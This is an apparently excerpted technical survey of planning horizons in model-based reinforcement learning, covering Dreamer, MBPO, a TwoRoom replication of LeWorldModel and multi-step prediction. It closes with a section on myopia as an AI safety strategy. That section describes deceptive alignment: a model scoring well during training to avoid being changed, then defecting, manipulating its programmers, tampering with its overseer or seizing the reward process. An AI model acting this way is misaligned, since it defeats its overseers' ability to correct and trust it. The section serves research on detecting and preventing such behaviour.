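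The critic makes Dreamer less dependent on the length of its rollouts, but length still matters. *Dream to Control* compared several lengths and found that Dreamer was more robust to rollout length than PlaNet or the actor trained without a critic, and did well even with short rollouts. With 20-step rollouts, it did best or tied for best on all 20 tasks. However, in *Dynamic Horizon Value Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the first version of Dreamer to make a simulated walker run, and it failed to learn a good policy with 30-step rollouts.

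Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to model error. Their remedy relies on networks' tendency to reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. For each state, their agent runs rollouts from both the real image and its reconstruction, and computes a value at every length up to a maximum. It then averages over the lengths at which the two values agree best. This agent learned faster than Dreamer and reached better final performance on several visual control tasks.

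Model error is also why MBPO keeps its rollouts short. MBPO starts them from states the agent has visited, so even a one-step rollout can begin deep into an episode. Errors build up over only the k steps of each rollout. But the starting states come from older policies, and the current policy might visit different ones. A longer rollout gives the current policy more time to reach the states it would visit.

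*When to Trust Your Model* derives a bound that weighs these effects against each other. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states when the current policy acts. After combining two of its terms, the bound says that the policy's true return can fall short of its return in the branched rollouts by at most

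2r_max[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

where r_max is the largest reward. Adding one step to a rollout of length k lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the second by ε_m/(1 − γ). It therefore pays to lengthen the rollout for as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If ε_m is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

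A more conservative version of the bound measures the model's error only on the old data, and replaces ε_m with ε_m + 2ε_π in the second term. The best rollout length is then always zero, because an extra step removes at most ε_π from the bound and adds more than twice that. The case for using the model therefore depends on its predictions staying accurate when the policy changes. Both versions are also very loose. At the values above, the limit on the shortfall is several times the highest possible return, so the bound indicates whether to lengthen or shorten rollouts but not how long to make them.

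MBPO accounts for reward beyond its short rollouts because it trains a critic on the simulated steps. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how an agent can become short-sighted if it maximizes only the reward within branched rollouts. In the extreme case where these rollouts have a discount factor of 0, the best policy for them ignores all future reward, however small the model's error is.

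Short rollouts also keep learning more stable in agents that differentiate through the model, as the first Dreamer does. The effect of the first action on the last state is a product of one factor per step, much like the growth of error in a rollout. If each step multiplies small differences by 1.1, the effect grows by a factor of about 4 over 15 steps and 17 over 30. Small random differences between rollouts then cause large differences in the calculated updates, and learning becomes unstable. This instability could also have contributed to the failure on the walker task, since that experiment did not separate its effect from that of model error.

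The best rollout length for reaching relevant states may therefore differ from the best length for computing stable updates. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses a separate rollout for each purpose. A long "distribution rollout" starts from a recorded state and follows the current policy to produce states the policy would be likely to visit. From those states, the agent runs a short "training rollout" with a critic's estimate at the end, and differentiates only through this short rollout. On standard continuous-control tasks, this method needed less experience and less computing time than existing model-based methods. The critic still sets the planning horizon, which can be much longer than either rollout.

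### Acting for the future without predicting it

When DreamerV3 acts, the encoder and memory summarize what the agent has observed, and the actor picks an action. After training, deleting the critic, the reward predictor and the network that predicts future states would not change the agent's behaviour. In the running example, the trained actor may have learned only a tendency to choose B whenever B is available. The calculation that identified B as the better choice was done during training, so the agent does not have to repeat it when it acts.

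Evidence that a trained agent never simulates the future therefore does not show that the agent is myopic.

The planning horizon of such an agent is also harder to change. Removing the terminal value from a controller without a learned policy immediately makes it short-sighted, but removing Dreamer's critic after training, or lowering its discount factor, does not change what the actor does. The designers would have to retrain the actor to shorten the planning horizon.

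Because Dreamer's actor changes only through training, the agent is also slower to adapt. If B's reward fell from 10 to 0.5 after training, a planner with an updated reward model would switch to A at its next decision, whereas Dreamer's actor would keep choosing B until more training changed it.

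## TwoRoom: when better one-step prediction does not give better long plans

Unlike Dreamer's actor, which needs more training before it can pursue a new reward, LeWorldModel can pursue a new goal without further training. It learns only a world model and receives the goal as an image when it plans. It is trained to predict one step ahead, so it is convenient for testing whether better one-step prediction leads to better long plans. In TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, success rose with one-step prediction accuracy for nearby goals but not for distant ones.

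### How LeWorldModel predicts and plans

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained their model on recorded images and actions, without rewards. An encoder network converts each image into an embedding, which is a list of 192 numbers. A predictor network takes the current embedding and an action, and outputs the next embedding. The loss is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted embedding and zₜ₊₁ is the one that the encoder computes from the real next image. Like MuZero, the model never has to reconstruct an image.

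With the first term alone, the encoder could give every image the same embedding, which would make every prediction perfect and the model useless. The SIGReg term prevents this by projecting a batch of embeddings Z onto 1,024 random directions and penalizing each projection for departing from a normal distribution, so the embeddings have to stay spread out. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

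Each model step covers five environment steps, and the predictor receives the five actions as one block. To plan, the agent encodes the current image and the goal image, then uses the cross-entropy method to find five blocks of actions whose predicted final embedding is as close as possible to the goal's. It carries out all five blocks, or 25 environment steps, before planning again.

The planner scores a plan only by the distance between the two embeddings, so this distance acts as a terminal value with no rewards before it. A goal more than 25 steps away can still affect the plan, since the planner selects plans that end nearer to it. However, TD-MPC2 learns its terminal value from rewards, while nothing in LeWorldModel's training makes the embedding distance reflect the number of steps remaining.

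In TwoRoom, the agent is a dot that moves between two rooms separated by a wall with one door. The training data is 10,000 episodes of a noisy hand-written policy that heads for the door and then for a target in the other room. TwoRoom was the simplest of the four tasks Maes and colleagues tried, but LeWorldModel did worse on it than two similar world models. They suggest that SIGReg suits such simple data poorly, because it spreads the embeddings over many dimensions when the agent's position has only two. A linear formula could still recover the position from the embeddings almost exactly, so they attribute the shortfall to the predictor or the planning procedure.

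### Three models on the same fifty episodes

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel for TwoRoom from the paper and the released code. Singh's first models learned poorly because some details appeared only in the code, not in the configuration files. For example, Singh had given the predictor only one of the five actions in each block. The movement implied by that action was typically off by 25.6 units, while a typical block moved the agent only 13.3 units.

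Singh then compared an early model, a corrected model, and the model Maes and colleagues released. The table gives each model's relative one-step error, which is its prediction error divided by the error of assuming nothing moves. A goal "25 steps away" is the position the recorded agent reached 25 steps after the start. Each success rate comes from the same 50 episodes, and success means getting within 16 units of the goal.

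| Model | Relative one-step error | Goal 25 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For nearby goals, success rises with prediction accuracy, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. The evidence for the reversal at 100 steps is much stronger. With 50 steps allowed, the early model reached 23 goals that the released model missed, and missed 2 that the released model reached. Compared with the corrected model, the figures were 18 and 1.

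The released model's 84% success rate is close to the roughly 87% that Maes and colleagues reported, so Singh's set-up probably matches theirs for nearby goals. The version of their paper that Singh used described goals 100 steps away and a limit of 150 steps, but the released model succeeded only 14% of the time with those settings. The released configuration file and a later version of the paper both give a goal distance of 25 steps and a limit of 50. The published result therefore concerns goals no further away than the planner's search depth.

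### Why the accurate models overshot

With 50 steps allowed, the agent finished an average of 40.5 units from the distant goals when it planned with the early model. Random actions left it 111.1 units away, and the two more accurate models did worse than that, at 116.6 units for the corrected model and 122.5 for the released one. Some of their episodes ended 140 to 193 units from the goal in an arena about 192 units across. With the corrected model, the agent reached a goal 173 units away in 45 steps, so it could move fast enough. Singh concludes that the agent systematically travelled too far with the two more accurate models.

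More time helped the released and corrected models only a little. The agent carries out 25 steps of each plan, so a limit of 50 steps allows two plans and a limit of 150 allows six. The four extra plans raised the early model's success rate by 26 percentage points, but the released model's by only 2 and the corrected model's by 6. Each new plan starts from the agent's true position but uses the same model and scoring method.

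Singh suggests that an accurate model makes the differences between plans' scores clearer, so the search settles on actions close to the maximum. The score depends only on where the plan ends, so it doesn't penalize moving too fast along the way. A less accurate model would blur the differences and lead to more moderate actions. Singh did not test this explanation, and it seems incomplete, because an accurate model should also predict when a plan will end beyond the goal, and such a plan should score badly. Perhaps the model is much less accurate for five blocks of extreme actions than its one-step error suggests, or the distance between embeddings may be a poor guide to the real distance when the goal is far away.

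Liangyu Li, Shengzhi Wang and Qingwen Liu argued in *Beyond Euclidean Proximity* (2026) that a state's embedding can be close to the goal's even when the goal is hard to reach from that state. In TwoRoom, this should hurt plans that must first go around the wall. In another experiment relevant to this problem, Singh matched 110 goals in the same room as the agent with 110 equally distant goals in the other room.

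| Model | Success, same room | Success, other room |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 79.1% | 40.0% |
| Early model, with the scale of its actions corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| Corrected model | 14.5% | 20.9% |

Singh preregistered the design, and the first result was highly significant, but the effect shrank when the action scale was corrected and disappeared in the corrected model. Difficulty finding the door can't be the main reason that model struggled with distant goals, because it also missed most goals in the same room. The experiment does not rule out other problems with using embedding distance as a score.

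### How far the TwoRoom result goes

The three models differ in more than accuracy. The early model receives one image at a time, while the others receive three. Singh also trained the early model with a lower learning rate and a weaker SIGReg penalty than the corrected one. Any of these differences could have contributed to the overshooting. Singh trained each model with only one random seed, so another training run might give different results. Small changes to a model can also affect planning. Recalibrating a normalization layer in one model changed its prediction loss by less than 2% but changed the outcome of 7 out of 50 planning episodes.

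The distant goals are also unusual. No recorded episode is longer than 101 frames, so only episodes that ran out of time contain a goal 100 steps from the start. In 98.5% of those episodes, the goal is the place where the recorded policy ended up after failing to reach its own target. The goals were still reachable, since a planner that knew the true positions reached all 220 goals in the wall experiment within the step limit.

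The result therefore shows that better one-step prediction does not always give better long plans, but it is weak evidence that accuracy itself harms planning. Choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would have given a 20% success rate on distant goals instead of 54%, or 26% instead of 80% with the longer limit.

### Predicting distant states directly

A possible remedy is to score the model on the long predictions that the planner will use. A one-step loss weights every step equally, but errors at some steps affect a long prediction more than others. If each step multiplies existing errors by 1.1, an error in the first of 50 steps grows about 107-fold by the end, while an error in the last step does not grow. Li and colleagues point out that a loss on the final state accounts for this automatically.

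*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) uses a separate network for each number of steps ahead. Network h predicts the state h steps ahead from the starting state and the h actions taken. Every prediction in a rollout starts from the same true state. The policy can use a predicted state to choose the next action, but the model never takes one as input.

The paper bounds the error in a policy's total reward over H steps. With a one-step model, an error at step h can affect all H − h later rewards, so the bound multiplies each step's error by H − h and sums the results. With separate networks, each prediction affects only one reward, so the bound sums the errors without that factor. Suppose every prediction is off by 0.01, and an error of 1 in the state changes the reward by at most 1. Over 8 steps, the bound is 0.28 for the one-step model and 0.07 for the separate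 networks. However, this advantage depends on long predictions being about as accurate as short ones. If the error of network h is h × 0.01, the bound for the separate networks is also 0.28.

The agents looked up to 8 steps ahead in three small tasks (Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander). When they used the model's rollouts to train a value estimate, their returns with the multi-step model were equal to or higher than with the one-step model. In Lunar Lander, they also earned higher returns when they used the multi-step model to choose actions. The benefit of using a model was largest midway through training. Early on, both the model and the value estimate were poor, and later the value estimate was good enough that looking ahead added little.

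Using one network per distance takes a lot of compute for long plans. *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler model by Whitney and Fergus (2019) that jumps a fixed number of steps at a time. It was more accurate than a one-step model, and the cross-entropy method could plan with it. But the model skips the states in between, so Whitney and Fergus had to change the reward function. Skipping states matters less for a planner like LeWorldModel's, which scores only the final state.

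Benechehab and colleagues trained similar models on a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart. The models jumped 1, 2, 4, 10, 50 or 100 steps at a time. In general, models with longer jumps were more accurate at a given distance.

Li and colleagues' model, DPWM, predicts a distant state in one pass. A transformer turns the whole action sequence into a single embedding, and a second network combines this with the starting state to predict the final state. Training draws a new distance for each example, usually from 1 to 100 steps, and scores only the final state. To recover the states in between, one can give the model only the first action, then the first two, and so on, but training does not force these separate predictions to form a consistent path.

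To find out whether the longer training horizon or the network's design caused the improvement, Li and colleagues retrained ADM, which processes actions one after another. They compared training horizons of 3 and 100 steps. The table gives the average squared error for a simulated humanoid, on a normalized scale that differs from that of the figures given earlier.

| Steps predicted | ADM, trained up to 3 steps | ADM, trained up to 100 steps | DPWM, trained up to 100 steps |
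|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.345 | 0.270 |
| 16 | 0.432 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| 100 | 0.776 | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.888 | 0.348 | 0.323 |

The longer training horizon accounts for most of the improvement at long range, but it made ADM's one-step predictions about 2.5 times worse. The model with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long distances, so one-step accuracy was a poor guide to long-range performance, as in TwoRoom. This comparison is cleaner than Singh's because the two versions of ADM share the same design.

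A longer training horizon did not always improve DPWM's predictions. With a limit of 50 steps, errors rose sharply beyond 50 steps, while a limit of 100 kept predictions stable up to 200 steps. A limit of 400 performed about as well as 100 on familiar kinds of movement, except for larger errors at very short distances, and did better on random movements, which were unlike the training data.

These results all concern forecasting. Li and colleagues did not use DPWM to control anything, so it is unknown whether an agent would get more reward by planning with it.

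Most models that generate images still predict frames in sequence. DIAMOND, a diffusion world model for Atari games, takes its own predicted frames as input, as Dreamer 4 does, so its errors can compound.

### Training a one-step model on longer rollouts

Designers can also keep the one-step model and change only its loss. Benechehab and colleagues ran the model on its own predictions for h steps during training and minimized

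α₁ × (error after 1 step) + α₂ × (error after 2 steps) + … + αₕ × (error after h steps)

The training adjusts the model to reduce errors that build up over the whole rollout. The planner can still run the model one step at a time, with access to every intermediate state.

The results depend on how the loss weights the error at each step. Training only on the error after two steps made the model's one-step predictions worse but improved its long-range predictions. With equal weights, the most distant errors dominated the loss because they were the largest. When the model could learn the weights itself, it soon put almost all the weight on the one-step error, because that was the easiest to keep small. Weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step worked best. For h = 10, the best factor was 0.3, which puts about 70% of the weight on the first step and almost none on the tenth. However,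 because distant errors are larger, their share of the loss is larger than their share of the weight.

This loss greatly improved long-range predictions, but improved control little or not at all. The researchers trained policies inside each model on fixed datasets, then tested them in the real task and averaged the returns over three runs. On data from a partly trained policy, the return was 813 with the ordinary loss and 842 with the ten-step loss, a difference within the margin of error. On expert data, it was 807 with the ordinary loss and 730 with the ten-step loss, again with wide margins of error. On random data, it fell from 309 to 208, a drop too large for the margins of error to explain. When the agents alternated between collecting data and training, results did not differ significantly between the losses.

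Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, found a clearer role for the method when observations are noisy. They illustrate it with a system whose state is multiplied by an unknown number θ at each step. Suppose the state starts at 10, θ is 0.8, and each later observation has a random error of about 1. After one step, the true state is 8, and dividing the observation by 10 estimates θ with an error of about 0.1. After two steps, the true state is 6.4. Dividing the observation by 10 and taking the square root estimates θ with an error of about 0.06, because a small error in θ² here produces a smaller error in θ.

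The longer prediction can thus give a better estimate of a single step. In the example, the two-step estimate is better only if θ is above about 0.5, and it becomes biased when there is a lot of noise. In their simulations, giving equal weight to both steps reduced the random error without adding noticeable bias. They conclude that, for agents that learn from fixed data, one-step models are strong baselines when the environment is deterministic, while multi-step training is more useful when there is noise.

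Better long-range forecasts have therefore only occasionally improved agents' returns. The 2019 multi-step model improved returns, but only in small tasks with short searches, and latent overshooting had mixed results in PlaNet.

### Planning in larger units

Designers can also reduce how many predictions a long plan needs. LeWorldModel does this by predicting five environment steps at a time, so a 100-step plan would take 20 model steps instead of 100. However, LeWorldModel's search stops after five model steps.

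Predicting several steps at once reduces the error only if the model predicts the whole block more accurately than it could by chaining single steps. In the earlier example, a one-step model has an error of 0.01 per prediction and the system stretches differences by a factor of 1.1 per step, so the error can reach 11.6 over 50 steps. A model that predicts five steps at once needs only 10 predictions, but each of them stretches earlier errors by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. If its error per prediction is also 0.01, the total error can reach only 1.9. If its error per prediction is 0.061, which is what the one-step model could accumulate over five steps, the total can again reach 11.6.

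It can also restrict the plan. In Singh's tests, the planner held one action constant throughout each block, while the recorded policy varied its actions from step to step. The corrected model's relative error was 0.068 with the recorded actions and 0.116 with constant actions that produced the same movement.

A more flexible unit is a skill, a short learned behaviour that the planner treats as a single action. If an agent's skills, such as "go to the door", last 20 steps each, a 100-step plan takes five predictions, each of where a skill will end. This is much easier when skills have predictable results. An agent that steers towards the door as it goes will end up there from many starting positions, so a small error in the predicted start hardly affects the predicted end. The skill in effect gives the planner a stretching factor below 1, even if the underlying movements are unstable. However,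 the planner can consider only what its skills can do.

The length of each unit can vary. *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch et al., 2024) introduces THICK, which learns a world model with two levels. The lower level predicts every step, but part of its internal state changes only occasionally. The higher level predicts the situations in which that part changes. The number of high-level predictions in a plan therefore depends on how many such changes it involves, not on how long it lasts. In a task like TwoRoom, one change might be passing through the door, so crossing a larger room would take more low-level steps but no more high-level predictions.

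## The argument that short-sighted agents are safer

Most of the designers discussed so far treat a short planning horizon as a defect and try to fix it with terminal values, longer rollouts or skills. Some AI safety researchers would rather keep the horizon short, however capable the agent becomes. They hope a short-sighted agent would have no motive for an especially worrying kind of deception.

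### Premises and conclusion

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of deception deceptive alignment. Suppose training produces a model whose goal differs from the one its trainers intended, and the model learns that training will change it if it scores poorly. It then has a reason to score well, because a changed model might no longer pursue its goal. It does what the trainers want until it no longer needs to, then switches to its own goal, which the paper calls "defection". In extreme cases the model might also manipulate its programmers, who could otherwise shut it down or decide not to deploy it.

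Such a model in effect chooses option B. It could pursue its own goal a little at every step of training, but it gives this up for a larger gain afterwards. The argument for myopia has two premises:

1. Deceptive alignment costs an agent something it values now in return for more later, and so does gathering power for later use.
2. A myopic agent gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short limit, so it never makes that exchange.

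A myopic agent therefore has no reason to do either. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger set out this reasoning in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), mainly to look for gaps in it. Their example is an agent with a discount factor of zero whose goal is to imitate a human. A far-sighted imitator might give the human a simple plan today, because a human following a simple plan is easier to imitate tomorrow. The myopic imitator would not, since the simple plan would make today's imitation worse.

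The conclusion does not cover every kind of bad behaviour. Myopia does not prevent a lie that benefits the agent immediately, because such a lie involves no sacrifice. The length of the agent's horizon also matters. Joe Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Scheming AIs* that a model that pursues only reward within the current episode will plausibly try to seize control of the process that assigns the reward, if that would bring more reward before the episode ends. If episodes last a month, the model has up to a month to gain reward this way.

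### What has to be short

People may call an agent short-sighted because its world model makes inaccurate long-range predictions, because its training rewards only near-term results, or because the agent cares only about near-term results. Only the last meaning directly supports the argument, because the second premise is about what the agent cares about.

An inaccurate world model is a poor substitute for a short planning horizon. An agent that refrains from deceiving its trainers only because it cannot predict their reactions might start deceiving them once its model improves, just as the agent in the earlier example took on the 20-step plan once its predictions were reliable enough. An agent with a short-range model can also have a long planning horizon, as MuZero and Dreamer illustrate.

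Conversely, an agent can have an excellent long-range model and still be myopic, like the battery scheduler described earlier. In a comment on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger explains that he uses "myopia" to describe the goal at which designers direct the model's optimization, which can be as powerful as they like. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) argues that a model whose only goal is to make its next prediction accurate may still think about the future, because this helps it predict the present. For example, working out what a chess player was planning helps predict the next move in a recorded game. Holtman's short-horizon agent, the subject of the next section, combines a full world model with limited planning by design.

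Myopic training is the hardest of the three to tell apart from actual myopia. Xu and Hubinger distinguish it from "myopic cognition", in which the agent's own reasoning is myopic. They write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and that nobody has yet worked out precisely what myopic cognition is.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith gives an example of the gap. Suppose a training process rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes can earn the same reward as one that wants as many as possible over all time. Coins collected later never affect the reward, so training doesn't directly push the model to care about them, but it also doesn't discourage caring about them unless that reduces the number it collects within the ten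 minutes. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for effects a trillion years ahead. Some humans still try to influence the future on that scale.

### A button that pays now and costs later

Even a truly myopic agent may not always behave myopically. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with an environment where the agent can choose whether to press a button. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. They assume that the agent's objective exactly matches the environment's reward.

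For an agent that discounts the next episode by γ, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ. An agent therefore presses if γ is below 0.1, including when γ = 0, and a more far-sighted agent refrains. Refraining has the same structure as deceptive alignment because the agent gives up reward now to get more later, so the designers want an agent that reliably presses in this environment.

Suppose instead that each press carries a penalty of 10 for every agent past step 1,000, including the one that pressed if it is past that step. An agent that knows it is at step 3 still presses, because the penalty does not apply to it. But if the agent is unsure of its position and assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains once p exceeds 10%. If it considers each of 2,000 steps equally likely, p is 50% and pressing is worth −4. The agent then acts in the interest of later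 steps even though it cares only about its own. Xu and Hubinger suggest that an agent unsure whether it is in training or already deployed might behave deceptively for the same reason.

The original environment has a second difficulty if the agents in successive episodes are copies of one another. The table shows what an agent receives, including any penalty from the previous episode.

| | Previous agent refrained | Previous agent pressed |
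|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | −9 |
| Refrain | 0 | −10 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns. But if all the agents reason alike, either they all press and each gets −9, or they all refrain and each gets 0 (apart from the first, which has no predecessor). An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose will therefore refrain, although its choice cannot affect the past.

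As a remedy, Xu and Hubinger propose looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that followed it would always defect against copies of itself, never doubt which step it was at, and never turn itself into an agent that reasons differently. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, meets much of this description. They point out that it fails the last requirement, because agents that follow it do worse in many such problems and so have an incentive to change how they decide. However, that incentive seems weak for an agent with a discount factor of zero, which gains nothing from deciding better later.

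Readers of the post disagreed about how hard the remedy would be. One thought that giving an AI such specific beliefs about its situation might be about as hard as aligning it. Another argued that common training methods already push reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas if the training environments include them. This reader still considered uncertainty about the agent's situation a notable concern.

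### Why learning might favour the near term

If training methods tended to produce myopic agents anyway, the gap between myopic training and myopic cognition would matter less. Abram Demski argues for something close to this in *Partial Agency* (2019). Suppose a network answers a series of questions, and a slightly wrong answer to one question makes the next one easier. Say the wrong answer loses 1 point and the easier question earns 10. The 10 points reinforce the part of the network that answered the easy question, not the part that made it easy. A part that exploits easy questions but never gives the wrong answer gets the 10 points without losing the 1. It finishes each round a point ahead of a part that does both, so its influence grows until the manipulation stops and the network no longer earns the 10 points.

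Reinforcement learning usually avoids this outcome by crediting actions with later rewards. Demski thinks it still favours the near term to some extent, because learning requires repeated attempts with feedback and discounting gives the far future little weight.

Demski names two weaknesses in the argument. If a single planner inside the network both manipulates the questions and exploits the result, other parts may be unable to benefit from its strategy, so the planner gets all the reinforcement. A planner could also have long-term goals but give near-sighted answers throughout training. Hubinger raised a similar point in the comments and added that far-sighted algorithms may be simpler than near-sighted ones, so training could favour them. Demski replied that if training penalizes manipulation, manipulators should eventually lose, however simple they are. That penalty would not affect a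 planner that never manipulates anything during training.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, doubted that designers could keep a capable model's foresight limited in the way they chose. He argued that a model whose actual goal is to maximize some simple function of the world's whole history can infer what its training left out.

### Episodic and myopic learning

In a follow-up, *Defining Myopia* (2019), Demski distinguishes episodic learning from myopic learning. In episodic learning, nothing the agent does in one episode affects its rewards in another, so an agent that ignores later episodes loses nothing, and one that cares about them has no reason to act differently. Myopic learning can also take place where present choices do affect later rewards, and the agent then has to pass up gains.

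Demski distinguishes kinds of myopia by how much weight an agent gives each reward when making each decision. Under "absolute" myopia, the agent gives full weight to the reward that immediately follows the decision and none to any other. Under episodic myopia, it gives full weight to every reward in the same episode as the decision. Demski proposes calling an agent's objective myopic if no single set of weights fits all its decisions. Absolutely myopic agents can therefore work against themselves. In the button environment, for example, each agent presses the button and nearly all of them end up with −9. Ordinary discounting with γ above zero is not myopic by this definition, because the relative weight of any two future rewards is the same in every decision.

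If episodes are separate, a myopic agent and a far-sighted one can behave identically, so testers cannot tell from good behaviour which kind they have. Hubinger explains that the button's penalty carries over into the next episode to break this separation and expose an agent that cares about later episodes.

### A discount factor of zero and an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran an experiment that resembles the button. They were concerned that systems such as news recommenders can improve their accuracy by changing their users instead of predicting them better. Making the learner myopic looks like a simple safeguard, since changing users improves accuracy only later.

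In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on whether it cooperates or defects now and on what it did one step earlier.

| | Cooperated last step | Defected last step |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But an agent with a discount factor of zero should defect, so Krueger and colleagues counted defection as passing the test.

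The basic agent consisted of a single number that set its probability of defecting. It learned only from immediate rewards and almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it compares their latest rewards and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though each learner's own updates used a discount factor of zero.

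Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested each separately. The first is that an outer loop can evaluate learners over more than one step, which favours those that benefit from their own earlier cooperation. With a different outer loop, which maximized total reward over the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1.

The second cause is a correlation between successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher, and cooperation looks better than it is. This can happen without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which here only estimates each action's average immediate reward and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the agent starts defecting repeatedly, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, which lowers the estimate for defecting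 until the agent returns to cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. This result required a particular starting point, including an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero is not enough to make the training process as a whole myopic. Its agent consists of one number and does not plan or care about anything, so the result does not establish that an outer loop creates agents with long-term goals.

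As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although in some runs with a small population and a short interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. But it did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had caused faster and larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service.

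Carlsmith concludes that the period designers call an episode may not be the period training optimizes over. He thinks outer loops may often exert much weaker pressure than the ordinary updates to a network's weights. For example, researchers who try several learning algorithms and keep the best are a kind of outer loop, but he expects the effect to be small enough to ignore. He recommends examining the details of each training process and running experiments.

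### How long-term goals could arise anyway

Even if the whole training process is myopic, the agent it produces might not be. Carlsmith points out that goals do not come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal still applies after the five minutes are over. Training does penalize the goal if it lowers the model's reward, as it would if the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century.

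The model may also measure time differently from its trainers. For instance, it might learn to finish within 100 keystrokes, and it is unclear how many hours or days that would allow once the model acts in the real world.

Training could also make a model's goal longer-term because a far-sighted model scores better. For example, a model might have a short-term goal of satisfying its curiosity, which lowers its reward somewhat. If that goal extended far enough into the future, the model would have a reason to score well now to protect its chance to explore later. Carlsmith is unsure whether training could produce this change, because training changes a model in small steps and each step would have to raise the reward. Making the model care slightly further ahead might not be enough for it to start deceiving.

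Designers can even create a long-term goal on purpose. If they want a model to raise a company's profits over the next year, they cannot wait a year to evaluate each action, so they might reward actions they expect to raise profits. As Carlsmith notes, the model might then learn to care about the evaluators' judgement, or about next year's profits. MONA, described later, relies on this kind of forward-looking approval. A model that learns by imitating people could also pick up their long-term goals along with their behaviour.

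One defence is to test for long-term goals and train against them. Trainers can offer a coin-collecting model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalize it for choosing the later coins. Carlsmith considers this promising as long as the model does not know that it is in training. If it does know, a model whose goal is to collect coins over all time may pass the test by taking the coins now to avoid being changed.

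This is why Hubinger, in the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*, expects it to be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce myopia by rewarding myopic behaviour. He favours training that also checks how the model reasons internally, but this requires knowing what myopia looks like inside a network. Researchers who study reward-seeking face the same problem. OpenAI notes that a model may value its grader's approval for its own sake or pursue it to protect some other objective. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes the second kind of model as reasoning that it will please its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Both kinds could behave alike in training, but only the second is deceptively aligned.

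### Myopic agents with unsafe goals

A myopic agent can also be unsafe because of its goal. Xu and Hubinger observe that an agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button" and act exactly like a far-sighted agent that pursues reward. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia alone is never enough to show that an agent is safe. A more realistic example is an agent whose goal at each moment is to do well in training. Xu and Hubinger consider this unlikely, because the goal is more complicated than most training objectives and they see no series of small improvements that would lead to it.

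An agent that wants immediate approval has an incentive to tamper with the overseer who gives it. Xu and Hubinger discuss letting the overseer judge an action from a state of mind that the action cannot influence. But the overseer has to learn something about the action to judge it, and the more information the agent provides, the more opportunity it has to persuade.

Carlsmith considers a model that wants only reward within the episode less dangerous than one that behaves well in order to gain power later, because trainers can expose the first kind with an honest test. They put the model in an episode where bad behaviour actually earns more reward, and give it credible evidence of this. The first kind then has good reason to misbehave openly, while the second has a reason to keep its goals hidden. The test depends on the model believing what it is told, and it may not if the trainers have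 deceived it before.

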